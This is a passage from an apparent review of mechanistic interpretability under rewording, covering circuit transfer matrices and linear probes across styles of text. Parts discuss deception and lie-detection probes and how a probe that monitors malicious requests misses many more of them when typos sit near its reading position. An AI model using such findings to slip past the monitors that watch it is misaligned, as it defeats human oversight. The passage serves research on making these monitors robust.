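Wu and colleagues conclude from their results that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible if different templates engage different circuits, because a task can be expressed in an unlimited number of templates. They also argue that an intervention that works on known templates may then fail on new ones. They therefore propose defining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit.

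A few circuits may be enough to cover a task that can be worded in unlimited ways. Wu and colleagues' 30 agreement templates fell into two groups, and so did the 30 combinations of name order and wording that Franco and colleagues tried in GPT-2 small. If new templates nearly always joined one of the existing groups, two circuits would cover the task almost completely. Researchers could check this by drawing new templates at random from a large collection. If 30 new ones all joined the existing groups, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of the templates in the collection fall outside those groups. Pythia-160M might well fail this test because it had many small clusters.

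The proposed definition is most useful for steering. Wu and colleagues suggest using the similarity between circuits for different templates to judge how far to trust an intervention. This is sensible if low overlap predicts that the intervention will fail.

As a definition of a task, however, the proposal depends heavily on choices that have nothing to do with the task. Someone has to decide how much overlap makes two circuits the same, and no threshold is guaranteed to sort prompts into consistent groups. Suppose three prompts, A, B and C, have circuits of 100 edges each. A and C each share 75 edges with B (a Jaccard index of 0.6), but only 50 with each other (0.33). With a threshold of 0.5, A and B would be the same task, and so would B and C, but A and C would not.

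Defining tasks by their circuits would also make the number of tasks depend on the method. Franco and colleagues got clearer divisions from signals than from components, so the same prompts could count as one task at one level of detail and two at another. Méloux and colleagues found nearly disjoint circuits for a single dataset under two settings, so that dataset would count as two tasks. When EAP-IG finds a circuit for a paraphrase but misses it for the original prompt, a search error would put the two prompts in different tasks.

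Comparing models would also become difficult. IOI would be two tasks for GPT-2 small, more for Pythia-160M and an uncertain number for Gemma-2 2B. One could no longer ask which model does IOI most uniformly, because each would be uniform on every task in its own list. A model that gave a wrong answer after a rewording could likewise count as doing some other task.

Wu and colleagues themselves still need the ordinary definition of a task. They ask whether training could lead models to use a single circuit "for tasks defined in human terms", which makes sense only if the task is fixed before anyone looks at the circuits. They also argue that a model with separate circuits for different templates is redundant, and therefore less intelligent than one that compresses them into a single algorithm. This argument works only if the templates pose the same task and a single algorithm would be more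 efficient. The second assumption may be wrong where a simple route is available. For example, a model that can read a noun's number at the final position gains nothing from a general procedure for finding distant subjects.

It would be clearer to call the set of inputs that engage a circuit its scope. Researchers could then define the task by human judgment, measure the scope by experiment and report how much of the task it covers. By this definition, GPT-2 small has at least two circuits for IOI, and the scope of each is about half the prompts in a balanced dataset. Saying that a circuit is invariant across wordings would mean that its scope includes every wording of the task, which an experiment could disprove.

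## Experiments that carry a circuit from one set of inputs to another

A model usually contains several subgraphs that can each do a task, so low overlap between the edges of two circuits is weak evidence of two mechanisms. A transfer test checks whether the circuits perform the same function by taking a circuit found on one set of prompts and measuring its faithfulness on another.

### Many circuits for one computation

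Suppose a model sends the recipient's name to the output along two parallel paths, and either path alone is enough to produce the name. A search that removes edges one at a time keeps whichever path it tests last, so two searches that remove edges in different orders can find circuits with no edges in common.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. For each circuit, on average, 536 ways of assigning logic gates to its neurons were consistent with the activations. Starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that carry out its steps didn't give a single explanation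 either. Two different algorithms for XOR both fitted the network perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely. Méloux and colleagues conclude that mechanistic explanations are not identifiable under the field's current criteria. In their toy networks, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The problem shrank when a network had to compute up to four logic gates at once. These counts treat circuits that differ by a single connection as different, so they exaggerate the number of distinct explanations. A toy network may also have more spare capacity for its task than a language model has.

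Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2 small. Their search learns which edges to keep and sets all the others to zero, so the circuit has to do the task without them. They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges from the first circuit. For IOI, this gave two circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that both chose the right name every time. The two shared 96 edges (a Jaccard index of 4.1%), while two random sets of those sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, the overlap between two good circuits was 5% to 11%.

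When Chen and colleagues ran the IOI search 20 times without the penalty, only 20 edges appeared in every circuit, out of 6,560 that appeared in at least one. They take this as evidence against a common core, but an edge that 85% of searches find has only a 4% chance of appearing in all 20, so this count would leave out most of a substantial core. By chance alone, practically no edge would appear in all 20 circuits. With the penalty, 11 edges still appeared every time, and intersecting circuits in this way produced an 11-edge circuit that was right on more than 90% of prompts, which looks rather like a core.

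The smallest circuit they found has three edges, running from the input through the first MLP and head 10.7 to the output. It chose the right name 86.7% of the time. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the score of the names it attends to. With its other inputs at zero, the head may attend to every word about equally and so lower the score of the name that occurs twice. The full model may not find the answer this way.

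The effect of excluding these three edges depended on wording. Removing them from the circuits that Chen and colleagues had found for the whole IOI dataset cut accuracy to 52.3% on average, about chance. When they searched again without allowing these edges, they found no circuit for that dataset with an accuracy above 80%. When they searched ABBA and BABA prompts separately, they found good circuits that used none of the three. The edges seem necessary only if one circuit has to handle both name orders, so a dataset of mixed wordings can produce a core set of edges that no single wording needs.

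*Query Circuits* compares the 500-edge circuits found from one randomly chosen IOI prompt and from its paraphrases with a circuit averaged over 1,000 prompts. All of these circuits shared 66 edges. Another 23 edges were in every circuit except the one found from the original prompt, so a search using only the original wording would have missed them.

### The transfer matrix

To find out whether the circuits for several wordings are interchangeable, a researcher can run each of them on prompts in each wording. Let f_ij be the faithfulness of the circuit found on wording i and tested on wording j. These scores form a square matrix, whose diagonal shows how each circuit does on fresh prompts in its own wording. Since some wordings are harder to reproduce than others, the fair comparison is between circuits tested on the same wording:

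d_ij = f_jj − f_ij

This is how much lower the circuit from wording i scores than wording j's own circuit. The invented scores below show the main patterns for two wordings, A and B.

| Pattern | A's circuit on A | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A | B's circuit on B | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 | Either circuit will do, even if they share few edges |
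| One-way | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.90 | B's circuit lacks something that A needs |
| Separate | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.90 | Different edges do the work, so configural invariance fails for edges |
| Weak wording | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.50 | The search failed on B, or the model hardly responds to B |
| Overshoot | 0.90 | 1.60 | 0.88 | 0.90 | A's circuit favours the right answer on B more than the model does |

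Even a perfect matrix does not establish metric or scalar invariance, because a transfer test carries over only a list of edges and the model computes new activations for the new prompts. Suppose the full model's effect is 6 in wording A and 3 in wording B, and the circuit's effect is 5.4 in A and 2.7 in B. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.9 in both, although the signal is only half as strong in B. Any shift in the baseline also cancels, as it does in patching.

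An interchange intervention tests more because it carries over an activation. The experimenter runs the model on a prompt in wording A where the recipient is Mary, copies an activation from that run, and inserts it at the corresponding place in a run on wording B where the recipient is Anna. If the model answers "Mary", its later components can use the signal from A just as they use the signal from B. The usual score is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source prompt's answer. If swaps between wordings work less often than swaps within one wording, the signal may differ between the wordings in strength, baseline or location.

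### Seventy-five circuits for copying a word

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran an unusually thorough set of transfer tests. They varied how common a prompt's words were but kept its form fixed, so their results apply to rewording only by analogy.

In their task, the model reads five random words, a target word, ten distractor words, and the first five words again, and should then predict the target. They sorted words into four bands by how often each occurs in the models' training data, and matched the bands for word length. A control condition drew words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each of five Pythia models, they made three independent datasets per condition and used ACDC to find a circuit for each dataset, which gave 75 circuits.

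The table compares the edges of these circuits, and then the share of prompts on which each circuit gives the right word.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own band | Accuracy on other bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
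| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Overlap within a band is the resampling baseline. It is low in the larger models, and overlap between bands is only slightly lower, though the difference is more than chance would explain. The circuits do almost as well on other bands as on their own, so the overlap of 0.366 in Pythia-1.4B does not by itself show that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

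Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70M parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges found in all five conditions reached only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy on their own, probably because the search picks among redundant routes and rarely picks the same one in all five conditions.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested the edges found in only one band by adding them to the edges found in all five. In Pythia-1.4B, these extra edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own band and by 0.733 on the others, so they helped about equally on every band. The same number of random edges raised accuracy by 0.010.

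A small, statistically significant advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 on the circuits' own band remained in every model. The test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, so it could rule out large differences. The results would also pass an equivalence test with a bound of 0.05, since the 95% confidence intervals put the advantage at roughly 0.045 at most.

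Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the remaining advantage to overwriting edges with values from corrupted prompts, but their evidence is weak. The advantage was no longer significant when they used zeros or average values instead. With zeros, however, the three largest models could hardly do the task, which left little to compare. With average values, the advantage in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B was about 0.07, more than twice as large as before, so the lack of significance does not show that the advantage is gone.

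The averages also don't show that circuits transferred much better from rare words to common ones than the reverse. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands were right on 92.1% of prompts with common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were right on only 71.7% of prompts with rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger and containing most of the edges in the common-word circuits. Rare words may also be harder for any circuit. Either way, a circuit found using only common words would be noticeably incomplete for rare ones.

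Their interchange interventions swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the answer followed the source prompt at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band. But they compared bands at the layer where swapping worked best, and that layer was late in every model (layer 11 of 12 in Pythia-160M, for example). By then the model may have finished working out the answer, and a swap would carry the answer over regardless of how the model had found it. So the result shows that the bands represent the answer compatibly, but it is weaker evidence that the earlier steps are the same.

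To show that they could have found a difference if there had been one, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten tiny transformers on a task with two distinct rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines whether the model should copy a word from the prompt, as in the main task, or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorized table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling attention heads damaged only the copying rule and disabling MLPs damaged only the memorized one, which confirmed that the rules used different components.

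The same search and comparison then separated the two rules in all six. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly to new data for that rule. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.211, and the edges found only in one rule's circuits contributed nothing to the other rule. This shows that the method can detect a large difference, but not that it would distinguish two wordings that share most of a mechanism and differ in one step.

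The results of these tests depend heavily on which edges the experimenter keeps when scoring a circuit. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the edges common to all five conditions with and without their components' other outgoing edges. Including the other edges raised accuracy by 22 points in the smallest model and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. A circuit scored with these extra edges will seem to transfer well to almost any wording, because the experimenter has put back many of the edges it was missing.

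A second set of 75 circuits, for subject-verb agreement, transferred between bands about as well as the first set. But the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger than those for common words, and in four of the five models, circuits transferred better from common words to rare ones than in the other direction.

The paper's closest experiment to rewording removes the ten distractor words, which shortens the prompt but keeps the rule the same. In Pythia-160M, transfer was again worse in one direction. The circuit found without distractors was right on 80.4% of standard prompts, compared with 92.4% for the circuit found on standard prompts. The standard circuit was right on 88.9% of the short prompts, compared with 82.7% for the circuit found on those prompts.

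Rewording usually alters a prompt more than either change does, because it moves words to new positions and may alter the grammar. ACDC, as used here, keeps or drops an edge for all positions at once, so the model could use the same edge at different positions in two conditions and the conditions would still seem to share a circuit. This matters little when the layout is fixed, but it could hide a real difference when prompts are paraphrased.

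### Altered IOI sentences and worst cases

Researchers had tested the IOI circuit on new inputs before anyone built a transfer matrix. Nainani and colleagues ran the original circuit on their sentences with a repeated recipient, in which "Mary was happy" stands between the two halves of an ordinary IOI sentence. If the circuit crossed out repeated names, it should have failed. Instead it preferred "Mary" more strongly than the full model did:

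| Prompt | Full model's logit difference | Original circuit's logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| "Mary" occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| "Mary" occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The evaluation method itself led the circuit to the right answer. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path to the heads that detect repeated names, because no other name is repeated in ordinary IOI sentences. When the experimenters overwrite everything outside the circuit, those heads can no longer detect that "Mary" is also repeated, so the circuit suppresses "John" every time. In the full model, one of the heads involved divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names.

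Nainani and colleagues then searched for circuits on the altered prompts and found the same 26 heads. Adding ten edges, which let the circuit detect the second "Mary", brought faithfulness to 0.77. On prompts with three mentions, adding 20 edges brought it to 0.78. They call this strong generalization. All the original edges were reused partly because they started from the original circuit and added to it, but they did check that the same heads had the largest effects. Configural invariance holds for the heads but not for the edges.

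uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, found failures without altering the sentence frame at all. They took 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts for each of three published circuits, ran every combination, and looked for the worst cases. Their measure was the KL divergence between the next-word probabilities of the circuit and of the full model, which is zero if the two are identical. For the IOI circuit, the average was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. If the model were certain of the next word, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of only 0.6%.

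Many of the worst IOI cases involved a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. The greater-than circuit did much better, and its most likely answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. Their test is harsher than the original ones because it combines each clean prompt with unrelated corrupted prompts that may mention different objects and places. Still, if changing the object can make a circuit fail, a failure on a paraphrase may come from a single word rather than from how the paraphrase presents the task.

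The problem that Nainani and colleagues found in one circuit is general. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that overwriting the rest of the model changes the inputs to the circuit's own components. They compared pairs of equally large circuits from four search methods. In 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched the model's answers less often on new prompts. When they restored some of the overwritten signals in 100 selected cases, the faithfulness ranking reversed in 96. Their measure of matching answers also involves overwriting the rest of the model, so it isn't an independent standard. But their result means that a high or low entry in a transfer matrix may partly reflect how well a circuit works with the overwritten values, which rewording can also change.

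### Thirty-two variants of four tasks

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) come closest to a transfer matrix for rewording in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, which were IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, where the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one box. The variants differ in syntax (active or passive, for instance), in complexity (two or three people in an IOI sentence) or in subject matter (names or single letters). The researchers found a circuit for each variant with EAP-IG and ran it on other variants of the same kind, in GPT-2 small and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

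A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit fell short of the variant's own circuit by more than the noise in the test prompts. Across the three models, the 136 pairs of variants divided as follows:

| Task | Transfer works both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
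| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures to transfer were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts that ask about the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such prompts but 0.27 on prompts that ask about the eighth. Overlap between circuits was a poor predictor of transfer. The median Jaccard index was similar for pairs that transferred in both directions (0.54) and in one direction (0.55), and was clearly lower only for pairs that transferred in neither (0.45).

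These counts probably overstate the failures. Rai and colleagues estimated the noise by resampling the test prompts while keeping the circuits fixed. This leaves out the variation from repeating the search, so a second circuit from the same variant might also have failed their test. They also counted any shortfall above the noise as a failure, however small. Many of the variants change more than the wording, since tracking eight items is harder than tracking one.

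Another of their experiments shows why each circuit in the matrix should come from a single wording. They mixed addition and entity binding prompts in equal parts and searched for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the circuits found on each task alone scored. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the one found on entity binding alone scored 0.12 on addition. Nearly all the edges of the mixed circuit were also in one or both of these separate circuits. A circuit found on a mixture of wordings could likewise pass a transfer test on each wording just by containing several mechanisms.

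### Circuits that work on almost anything

A circuit might also transfer to a new wording because its components are useful for nearly every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested for this in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks that include IOI, addition and school science questions. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% by estimated effect on at least half of that task's 1,000 prompts.

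They call a circuit consistent if it covers most of the components each prompt uses, and specific if removing it harms its own task more than removing another task's circuit does. With whole attention heads and MLPs as components, the circuits were consistent, covering a median of 89% of the components each prompt used. But they were not specific, because removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. With individual MLP neurons as components, the difference was 29.4 points, but the circuits covered a median of only 4% of the neurons each prompt used.

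These figures come from EAP-IG. With a different method of estimating effects, the difference for whole components was 5.4 points, and the contrast with neurons remained. Overlap between circuits depended more on the method than on the task. Circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56 when both were found by EAP-IG, whereas circuits for the same task found by the two methods had an index of 0.23.

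A circuit of heads and MLPs that survives rewording may therefore contain little that is specific to the task, so a transfer matrix should include an unrelated task. If a circuit scores 0.85 on a paraphrase and 0.80 on arithmetic, the paraphrase score is weak evidence that the circuit is specific to the task. Circuits of edges may do better on this check, as the failed transfers between addition and entity binding suggest. At the level of neurons, so few recur between prompts for the same task that there would be almost nothing stable to compare across wordings.

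### A full transfer study across paraphrases

No one appears to have published a transfer matrix for paraphrases of a single task. Feldhus and colleagues already have circuits for three wordings of each rating prompt, so they could produce one with a small extra experiment. Running each circuit on the others' prompts would show whether the low overlap between circuits after they renamed the prompt fields reflects different mechanisms or different choices among redundant edges.

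A larger study would need many paraphrases that don't accidentally change the task. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a paper on finding circuits from gradients, has a useful procedure for writing them. It uses five paraphrases of each base template, for instance 120 for 24 templates about people's professions. A list of forbidden words keeps all possible answers and more than 60 near-synonyms out of the sentence frames. For questions about coloured objects, the paraphrases vary connectives, question forms and clause order but keep the last token the same, so the model always answers from the same kind of position.

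With ten wordings and three searches per wording, each on fresh prompts, such a study would produce 30 circuits and 300 transfer scores. The repeated searches would show how far a second circuit from wording B falls short of the first on B's own prompts, a baseline that Rai and colleagues lack. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for 75 circuits. At that rate, the searches would take around 300 GPU-hours with ACDC, and they would take much less with EAP-IG.

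Testing every circuit on the same names and objects in every wording would allow paired comparisons. The researchers could test for equivalence within a bound set in advance, such as a shortfall of 0.05. They should also report the worst cases, which can give a useful warning even when the test set is small. A calculation by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso implies that the worst of 59 random prompts is, with 95% confidence, at least as bad as the true 95th percentile.

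To test metric and scalar invariance, the study would have to publish the circuits' effects as well as the ratios, and add interchange interventions between wordings. The interventions should target middle layers, before the model has computed its answer. They would also need a way to match positions, because the same role falls at different places in different paraphrases. One way is to label each word by its role, such as "second mention of the giver".

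Sun and Toneva's method could serve as a check that doesn't depend on which edges the search kept. It alters parts of a model that don't matter for the task and tests whether the resulting activations resemble another model's as closely as they resemble the original's. They calibrated it on transformers they had built to solve one problem using six known algorithms. On a scale from 0 to 1, models with related sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while sorting and counting models scored 0.01 against each other. For IOI, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 against each other and 0.73 or more within each family. Nobody has yet calibrated the method for one model under two wordings.

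The two name orders in IOI would be a good first case because GPT-2 small's circuits differ so clearly between them. If circuits found on ABBA prompts do as well on BABA prompts as BABA's own circuits do, and vice versa, then either set of edges is enough for both orders, and the difference matters little for what the model can do. If the transferred circuits do worse in both directions by more than the baseline, then swapping two names is enough to change which edges the model needs.

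## Probes, steering directions and sparse features under rewording

Probes can show whether a signal has weakened or its baseline has moved, which transfer tests of circuits can't do because they carry over only a list of edges. A linear probe is a direction in a model's activation space, and its reading for a prompt is how far the activation lies along that direction. Steering vectors are also directions, but researchers add them to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Sparse features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of many thousands, each ideally standing for one concept.

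The alarm example left out random scatter, so a new threshold could repair a metric failure as well as a scalar one. Real readings scatter, which makes the two failures easier to tell apart. If accuracy falls only at the original threshold, the baseline has probably moved, which is a scalar failure. If AUROC and accuracy at a new threshold also fall, the readings for the two classes overlap more than before. Either the probe responds less strongly to the difference between the classes (a metric failure) or its readings scatter more (a strict failure).

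### A truth probe in four styles of writing

Truth probes predict from a model's activations whether a statement is correct. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) took 500 questions from a US medical exam, each with one right and one wrong answer, and had a language model rewrite every question and answer in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, an abbreviated clinical note, and casual internet writing. They trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 in all four styles, in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

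These are the averages over the four models:

| Style | AUROC | Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | Accuracy at the best threshold for that style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Patient | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Casual | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Clinical note | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.62 |

AUROC was 0.095 lower on average in the three new styles. When a model from another company did the rewriting, AUROC fell by 0.079, so the drop isn't specific to one rewriting model.

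Mishra and colleagues conclude that a change of style preserves the ranking of the probes' scores but not their scale. Their evidence is that the best threshold varies widely with style. For Llama-3-8B, it was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patients' language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for casual writing. But accuracy fell by an average of 9.4 points at the fixed threshold and 7.6 points at the best one, so a wrong threshold explains only about a fifth of the loss. Most of the loss comes from greater overlap between the scores of right and wrong answers. The thresholds also look more unstable than they are because many of the probes' scores lie very close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.64 to 0.97 may reclassify only a few answers.

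The baseline does seem to move in some models, and not always in the same direction. One can work out how many answers each probe accepted as correct from its accuracy and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

| Model and style | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, textbook | 66% | 27% |
| Gemma-3-4B, clinical note | 11% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, textbook | 68% | 21% |
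| Qwen2.5-7B, clinical note | 83% | 75% |

On clinical notes, the probe in Gemma rejected nearly everything and the probe in Qwen accepted nearly everything, so no single correction would suit both models. The gap between right and wrong answers also shrank, from 39 to 7 percentage points in Gemma and from 47 to 8 in Qwen, so scalar and metric failures probably occur together.

Mishra and colleagues report each style at whichever layer gave the best AUROC for that style, so a model's textbook and clinical-note figures can come from probes in different layers. Part of the shift in baseline may therefore come from the difference in layers. They also chose the layer using the test questions, which inflates the results. Under other rules for choosing the layer, the average drop in AUROC ranged from 0.080 to 0.160.

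The rewriting tended to make right answers longer than wrong ones, so a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.77. On the exam's original answers, where counting words is nearly useless, the probes' average AUROC was 0.653. Mishra and colleagues argue that the length difference does not affect the comparison between styles, because one procedure produced all the texts. It could still matter if the probes relied on length, since length predicted the right answer better in some sets than in others.

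### Is the probe wrong, or is the signal weaker?

A probe can fail on clinical notes because it looks in the wrong direction, or because no direction separates right from wrong answers well in clinical notes. To find out, one can train another probe on clinical notes and compare. Mishra and colleagues trained a probe on each style and tested it on all four, which gives a transfer matrix like the one described for circuits:

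| Probe trained on | Tested on textbook | Patient | Clinical note | Casual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.728 | 0.631 | 0.696 |
| Patient | 0.778 | 0.790 | 0.640 | 0.702 |
| Clinical note | 0.731 | 0.697 | 0.684 | 0.662 |
| Casual | 0.757 | 0.746 | 0.660 | 0.730 |

In the three styles other than textbook, probes trained and tested on the same style had an average AUROC of 0.735, compared with 0.685 for the textbook probe. About half of the textbook probe's 0.095 drop is therefore a failure to transfer. The other half would remain even with a probe trained on each style, because the answers are harder to tell apart in those styles. The clinical notes are very short, so they may give the model less information.

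The matrix also shows one-way transfer. The patient probe did as well on textbook prose as the textbook probe, but the textbook probe lost 0.062 on patients' language. With 100 test questions, a difference this size in one cell could be partly noise. Still, textbook prose, the usual choice for training such probes, was not the best one here.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, studied only the strength of the signal. They altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, inverted word order ("Much to learn, you still have") and translation into French and Spanish. For each alteration they trained and tested new probes on the altered text, so a drop in AUROC can't be due to the probe having been trained on a different wording.

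For Llama 3.1 8B, AUROC on simple factual statements fell from 0.96 or higher as the text became less probable under the model. Translation lowered AUROC more than the change in probability would predict. The decline was just as steep for questions that the model answered correctly in an ordinary test. Haller and colleagues summarize each decline as a standardized slope, ranging from −0.07 for Gemma-3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B. With a single predictor, a fully standardized slope can't be below −1, so the direction of these slopes is easier to interpret than their size.

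Negation shows the opposite pattern. Haller and colleagues found that a non-linear probe trained on negated sentences did as well as one trained on the originals. Yet some of the most confident errors of Mishra and colleagues' textbook probe were on correct answers containing "not", such as one saying that a certain drug was not the likely cause. The information seems to be present in negated sentences, but a probe trained mostly on affirmative ones misclassifies them. Negation reverses a statement's truth, so it isn't strictly a rewording, but the same error could occur when a paraphrase replaces "is safe" with "is not dangerous".

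### Typos near the point where a probe reads

In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) examined a probe that reads Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the end of the user's message to detect malicious requests. They trained it on clean messages from 29 public datasets and tested it on messages with an average of 3.3 ordinary typing errors.

| | Clean messages | Messages with typos |
|---|---|---|
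| AUROC | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Malicious messages detected, with false alarms at 1% | 97.4% | 85.4% |
| Malicious messages detected, with false alarms at 5% | 99.5% | 96.7% |

The ranking hardly changed, but detection at a strict threshold fell by 12 points. David and colleagues found that moving the threshold does not restore the original performance, so a uniform shift in the scores cannot by itself explain the drop.

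The small change in AUROC is misleading because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a monitor with few false alarms uses only the extreme end of the range. Suppose the scores of harmless and malicious messages are normally distributed with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.998 then corresponds to a gap of 4.1 standard deviations between the two averages, and 0.993 to a gap of 3.4. That reduction alone would cut detection at 1% false alarms from 96% to 87%, close to what David and colleagues observed. The failure is therefore metric or strict.

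The errors affect the probe most when they are close to the position it reads. A single mistyped letter rotated the activation at that word by 43 to 56 degrees on average in three models, but less than 15% of this change remained about ten tokens later. The probe reads one position near the end of the message, and most of the test errors were also there.

Several comparisons support this explanation. A more complex classifier at the same position lost 12.5 points, slightly more than the simple probe, so a lack of capacity wasn't the problem. A linear probe on the average of the last 16 tokens lost only 0.9 points. David and colleagues also added a fixed text of about 30 tokens after each message, so that the wording just before the reading was the same every time, much as it would be with a standard final question. A probe trained to read at the end of that text lost 0.6 points.

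Averaging over more of the message can make a probe less robust. When every second word contained a typo, a probe that averaged over the whole message lost 16.8 points, while the single-position probe lost 6.9 and probes that weight the tokens unequally lost about 4.

In 94.6% of pairs, a judge model rated the clean and mistyped versions as leading to the same understanding of the request, so a probe's failure on reworded text is weak evidence that the model misunderstood the text. Haller and colleagues also read their probes at the final token, so typos there may have weakened the reading more than they weakened the model's knowledge. This can't be the whole explanation, because asking the model directly whether each statement was true also gave declining results.

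### The prompts that go into making a probe

The wording used to build a probe can also affect its accuracy. *Did you lie?* (2026) builds lie detectors by asking the model a follow-up question and reading its activations. It compares three versions, one with the question in the title and two that ask about honesty and truthfulness. The title question had the highest median accuracy, but the differences were small and inconsistent. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest answers) was 0.82 with the title question and 0.75 and 0.74 with the other two. In Qwen3.5-4B, the title question scored lowest, at 0.82, compared with 0.85 and 0.88 for the other two.

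The same paper includes a warning about fixed thresholds. Its reproduction of an earlier deception probe matched the published performance only when it copied the released code, which set the threshold from individual tokens, whereas the published description used whole responses. If a detail like this changes the result noticeably, comparing accuracy between wordings requires exactly the same threshold procedure for both.

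Larger changes to the training prompts had larger effects. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports on about 2,000 deception probes. Replacing the usual training prompts with prompts written for particular kinds of deception raised AUROC by 0.108 on average, about as much as Mishra and colleagues' probes lost from a change of style. Different prompts worked best on different test datasets. The prompts differ in meaning as well as wording, so the gain isn't due to phrasing alone. In a cluster analysis, the probes grouped around a smaller number of underlying directions, so many of the differently worded prompts produced nearly the same probe.

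The most dramatic failure on paraphrases is also the hardest to interpret. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers and the other on plausible wrong ones. Probes separated the copies' activations almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997, but AUROC dropped to near chance on paraphrases of the same questions.

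In four of the five models, the probes still worked almost perfectly on a different set of exam questions, which share less wording with the originals than paraphrases do. If the direction were tied to the questions' surface phrasing, as Zolfaghari concludes, it should have failed there too, so something else about the paraphrase test may explain the failure on paraphrases. The probes also have an unusual task, which is to identify which of two fine-tuned copies is running. In a control experiment, Zolfaghari found that fine-tuning leaves a strong trace in the activations whatever the training data contain.

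A change of dataset usually lowers a probe's performance more than a change of wording does. Mishra and colleagues' textbook probe lost 0.21 of AUROC on an Indian medical exam and 0.12 on another set of medical questions. In David and colleagues' experiments, AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92 on messages from a dataset the probe had not seen, even without added typos. Question format did not explain the loss on the Indian exam. AUROC went from 0.561 to 0.559 when Mishra and colleagues expanded the exam's terse questions into patient histories like those in the American exam and left the answers unchanged.

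### Sparse features that follow the phrasing

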